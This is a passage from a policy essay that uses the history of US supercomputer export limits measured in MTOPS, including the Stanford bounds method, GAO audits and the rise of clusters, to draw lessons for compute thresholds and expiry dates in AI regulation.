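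Expiry suits emergency orders because they restrict a company before anyone has fully tested the evidence. To extend an order, the official has to show again that the danger exists, so the company does not have to prove that the danger has passed. Expiry also guards against an administration that uses the power to punish a company it dislikes.

An expiry date is riskier for ordinary duties such as reporting incidents. It is meant to force legislators to reconsider the rule, but they may miss the deadline for reasons unrelated to AI. In September 2025, a federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed because Congress had not renewed it, and it did not take effect again until November. If a reporting duty lapsed in the same way, officials would lose part of the record they needed to decide whether to renew it. With a three-year term, the best ECI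 score could also rise by 42 points, at 14 points a year, before the law required anyone to review the threshold.

When a provision has an expiry date, whoever benefits from it has to get it renewed. Companies that dislike safety duties can simply wait for them to expire. But if a limit on state laws were about to expire, the same companies would have to ask Congress to extend it, and legislators could demand an updated federal threshold in return.

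## A precedent: US export limits on fast computers, 1990s to 2006

From the early 1990s to 2006, US exporters needed a licence to send computers above a performance limit to many countries. The limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government wanted to keep rival states from using fast computers to design weapons, break codes and track submarines. But ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, and officials raised it almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002.

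MTOPS measures a computer's speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. Officials calculated a machine's rating from its hardware, mainly the speed of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled, without having to run any software on it.

### How the limit moved

The limit grew out of a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, the two countries that made most of the world's supercomputers. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the two governments at first controlled about ten machines by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the governments agreed on a general limit of 195 MTOPS.

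From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America and Africa and parts of Asia. Most of the controversy concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing.

| Date announced | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers | Tier 2 |
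|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Merged with tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Merged with tier 1 |
| April 2006 | New measure | New measure | Merged with tier 1 |

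The first two rows show the single limit that applied before the tiers existed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives both 30,000 and 33,000 for tier 2 in February 2000, but the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) confirms 33,000. The rule that the Bureau of Export Administration published in October 2000 confirms the August limits.

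The limits stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose five times in two and a half years. By October 1999, single chips from Motorola and AMD exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, according to *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress. Exporting a desktop computer with one of those chips to a Chinese military laboratory therefore required a licence. President Clinton had announced a higher military limit in July, but it did not take effect until January 2000.

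The United States coordinated its limits with 32 other governments through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum on exports with military uses. In January 2002 it raised its own limit to 190,000, while the other members stayed at 28,000. They agreed to the higher figure that December, and the United States adopted the revised common list a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

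### The Stanford method

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman and colleagues, at Stanford University, to work out where the limit should be. They reasoned that a limit makes sense only between two bounds:

*L* < limit < *U*

The lower bound, *L*, is the speed of the fastest computer that rival states already have or that officials can no longer keep from them. The upper bound, *U*, is the lowest speed above *L* that any important military use needs. A limit below *L* burdens exporters without denying rivals anything. A limit above *U* lets rivals buy computers fast enough for a military use that officials could still have denied them.

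To estimate *L*, Goodman and colleagues considered how large, old and expensive each kind of computer was, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold them through dealers, and how easily an owner could add processors. Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers were among the fastest uncontrollable machines in 1995. The company had sold thousands of them, and a buyer could start with a small version and expand it without the company's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that officials lost control of such a machine about two years after it went on sale. That put *L* at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

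For *U*, they asked people who ran military programs to name the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. One group of uses, including radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

In 1995, then, officials could defend any limit from about 4,200 to 7,000. By 1997 *L* would pass 7,000, and officials would have to stop protecting the uses at that level. They could then defend a limit from 7,600 to 10,000. If no important use remained above *L*, the limit would have no purpose.

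The lower bound rises as fast machines spread. The speed needed for any one task tends to fall as programmers find more efficient methods, but new and more demanding tasks also appear. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. Updating *L* would take little work, since trade publications and sales estimates supplied most of the data, but updating the military requirements would take more.

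The government did not follow that schedule. The next study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), came out more than two years later, and the limits did not change for another year.

### What Congress required

After the government raised the limits in 1996, the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). Exporters now had to judge whether a buyer had military connections, which was difficult in China. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers.

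Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law gave the government information about these sales as well as control over them. Officials required a licence application for more than 10% of the notices, according to GAO findings cited at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

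The president could raise the limits but had to send Congress a report on three matters:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old limit and the new one
- all the significant military uses of such computers
- how those uses would affect national security

A higher notification level could not take effect until six months after the report. Congress shortened the notice periods in October 2000, and the increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March.

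### What the auditors found

GAO criticised the evidence from the start. Its 1998 review found that the Stanford study had little data to show which computers were uncontrollable. The study's estimates of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also had not examined what countries such as China could do with faster computers, because the government did not systematically collect that information. Officials could not explain the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, which was well below the study's lower bound.

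GAO also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated Cold War test. Its objection was reasonable, because American machines could reach China through dealers even if no foreign company sold anything similar. But the Stanford team's main worry, that buyers would upgrade machines after export, remained largely theoretical, because agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had done this illegally.

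The president's reports to Congress did not fill the gaps. The July 1999 report left out the effect on national security and instead discussed the economic importance of the computer industry. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The August report's statements about security relied on the 1998 study, which by its own account lacked the information to judge which countries could make use of the machines.

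The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had the weakest support. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traced it to a letter from a computer industry group. The president's report predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling computers of that speed, built from 32 Intel Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the companies in May, only one was making them. Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. The new limit exempted computers that could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

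Even given these reviews, raising the limits may have been justified. Chips were improving quickly, and several of the ten companies planned to sell such machines in 2003 or later, so the last increase may have been only a year or two early. But the administration mostly supplied evidence about the market, when Congress had asked for evidence about danger. The increases went ahead anyway because the law required a report but did not make anyone responsible for rejecting a poor one.

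### Why clusters broke the measure

An MTOPS limit applied to one machine at a time, but by 1999 engineers were linking ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. That was two and a half times the limit the president set for tier 3 in August 2000. The fastest mass-market chips then reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, so the ratings of about 20 of them would add up to 70,000. Anyone could buy the parts, and universities in India were already building such systems. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective, and government experts and industry representatives told the agency that MTOPS was out of date.

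A cluster was sometimes less useful than its rating suggested. It worked well when a problem split into independent pieces, as in some kinds of image analysis, but badly when the processors had to exchange data constantly. Goodman and colleagues describe a test of a weather model in which a group of linked workstations ran four times slower than a single-processor Cray supercomputer rated at 500 MTOPS, and adding machines beyond eight helped little.

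This explains an apparent contradiction in GAO's work. In 2000 it argued that clusters had made the limit ineffective, but in 2002 it objected that raising the limit would give China better machines than it could build from parts. Both claims could be true, depending on the task. A computer's MTOPS rating was the same for every task, so no single limit could be right for all of them.

It took more than five years after GAO's 2000 report to replace the measure. The 1997 law used MTOPS, and the Commerce Department said in 2002 that only Congress could replace that measure. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, weighted teraflops, which counts additions and multiplications of high-precision numbers. US regulations adopted it in April 2006, and the Federal Register's *Implementation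 of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) cites both the flaws of the old measure and the growth of clusters. The limit still became outdated under the new unit, and in June 2016 the president sent Congress a report on another increase, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### What carries over to AI

The Stanford method suits training compute well. The lower bound would be the amount of compute that too many developers can afford for officials to supervise them all. The upper bound would be the least compute that can produce a dangerous ability. Suppose the lower bound is 10^25 operations and the upper bound is 10^26. If training becomes six times as efficient each year and the same money buys 1.3 times as many operations, the bounds will meet in about 13 months. After that, no compute threshold could cover every dangerous model without also covering more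 developers than officials could supervise. Officials would need another measure, such as a test of the ability itself.

AI rules can face a problem like the one clusters posed for export limits, because a threshold for a single training run can miss what a company achieves by combining several smaller models. Lawmakers cannot foresee every such change, so it is risky to let officials revise the threshold's number but not its unit. The EU avoids that mistake because it has the power to add benchmarks to its definition.

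GAO's reviews suggest that a duty to justify each change does little unless an independent auditor checks the justification before the change takes effect. Checking takes time, and in 1999 officials had to keep screening sales of desktop computers because of the waiting period. A law could let an urgent change take effect provisionally and cancel it if the auditor found the evidence inadequate. The agency would also need its own data, because companies that want a threshold raised may be wrong about the market, as they were in 2002.

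AI regulators can test a finished model directly, whereas the export officials had to infer what a computer could do for a foreign army from its hardware. But anyone with a computer's specifications could work out its MTOPS rating, and training compute can't be worked out that way.

Officials raised the export limits largely because they could no longer stop the computers from spreading, even though the military uses were as dangerous as before. A domestic AI law, by contrast, can still bind a company after hundreds of others have caught up with it, provided the regulator has enough staff. Foreign developers and open-weight models pose the same problem as the computers did, in a harder form. In 1997 a Chinese weapons institute had to return a Sun computer it had obtained without a licence, but nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model.

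An export limit that was too low could lose an American company a sale to a Japanese rival, whereas a compute threshold that serves only as a first filter places little burden on developers if it is too low. Legislators can therefore be more cautious in setting a threshold than export officials could have justified.
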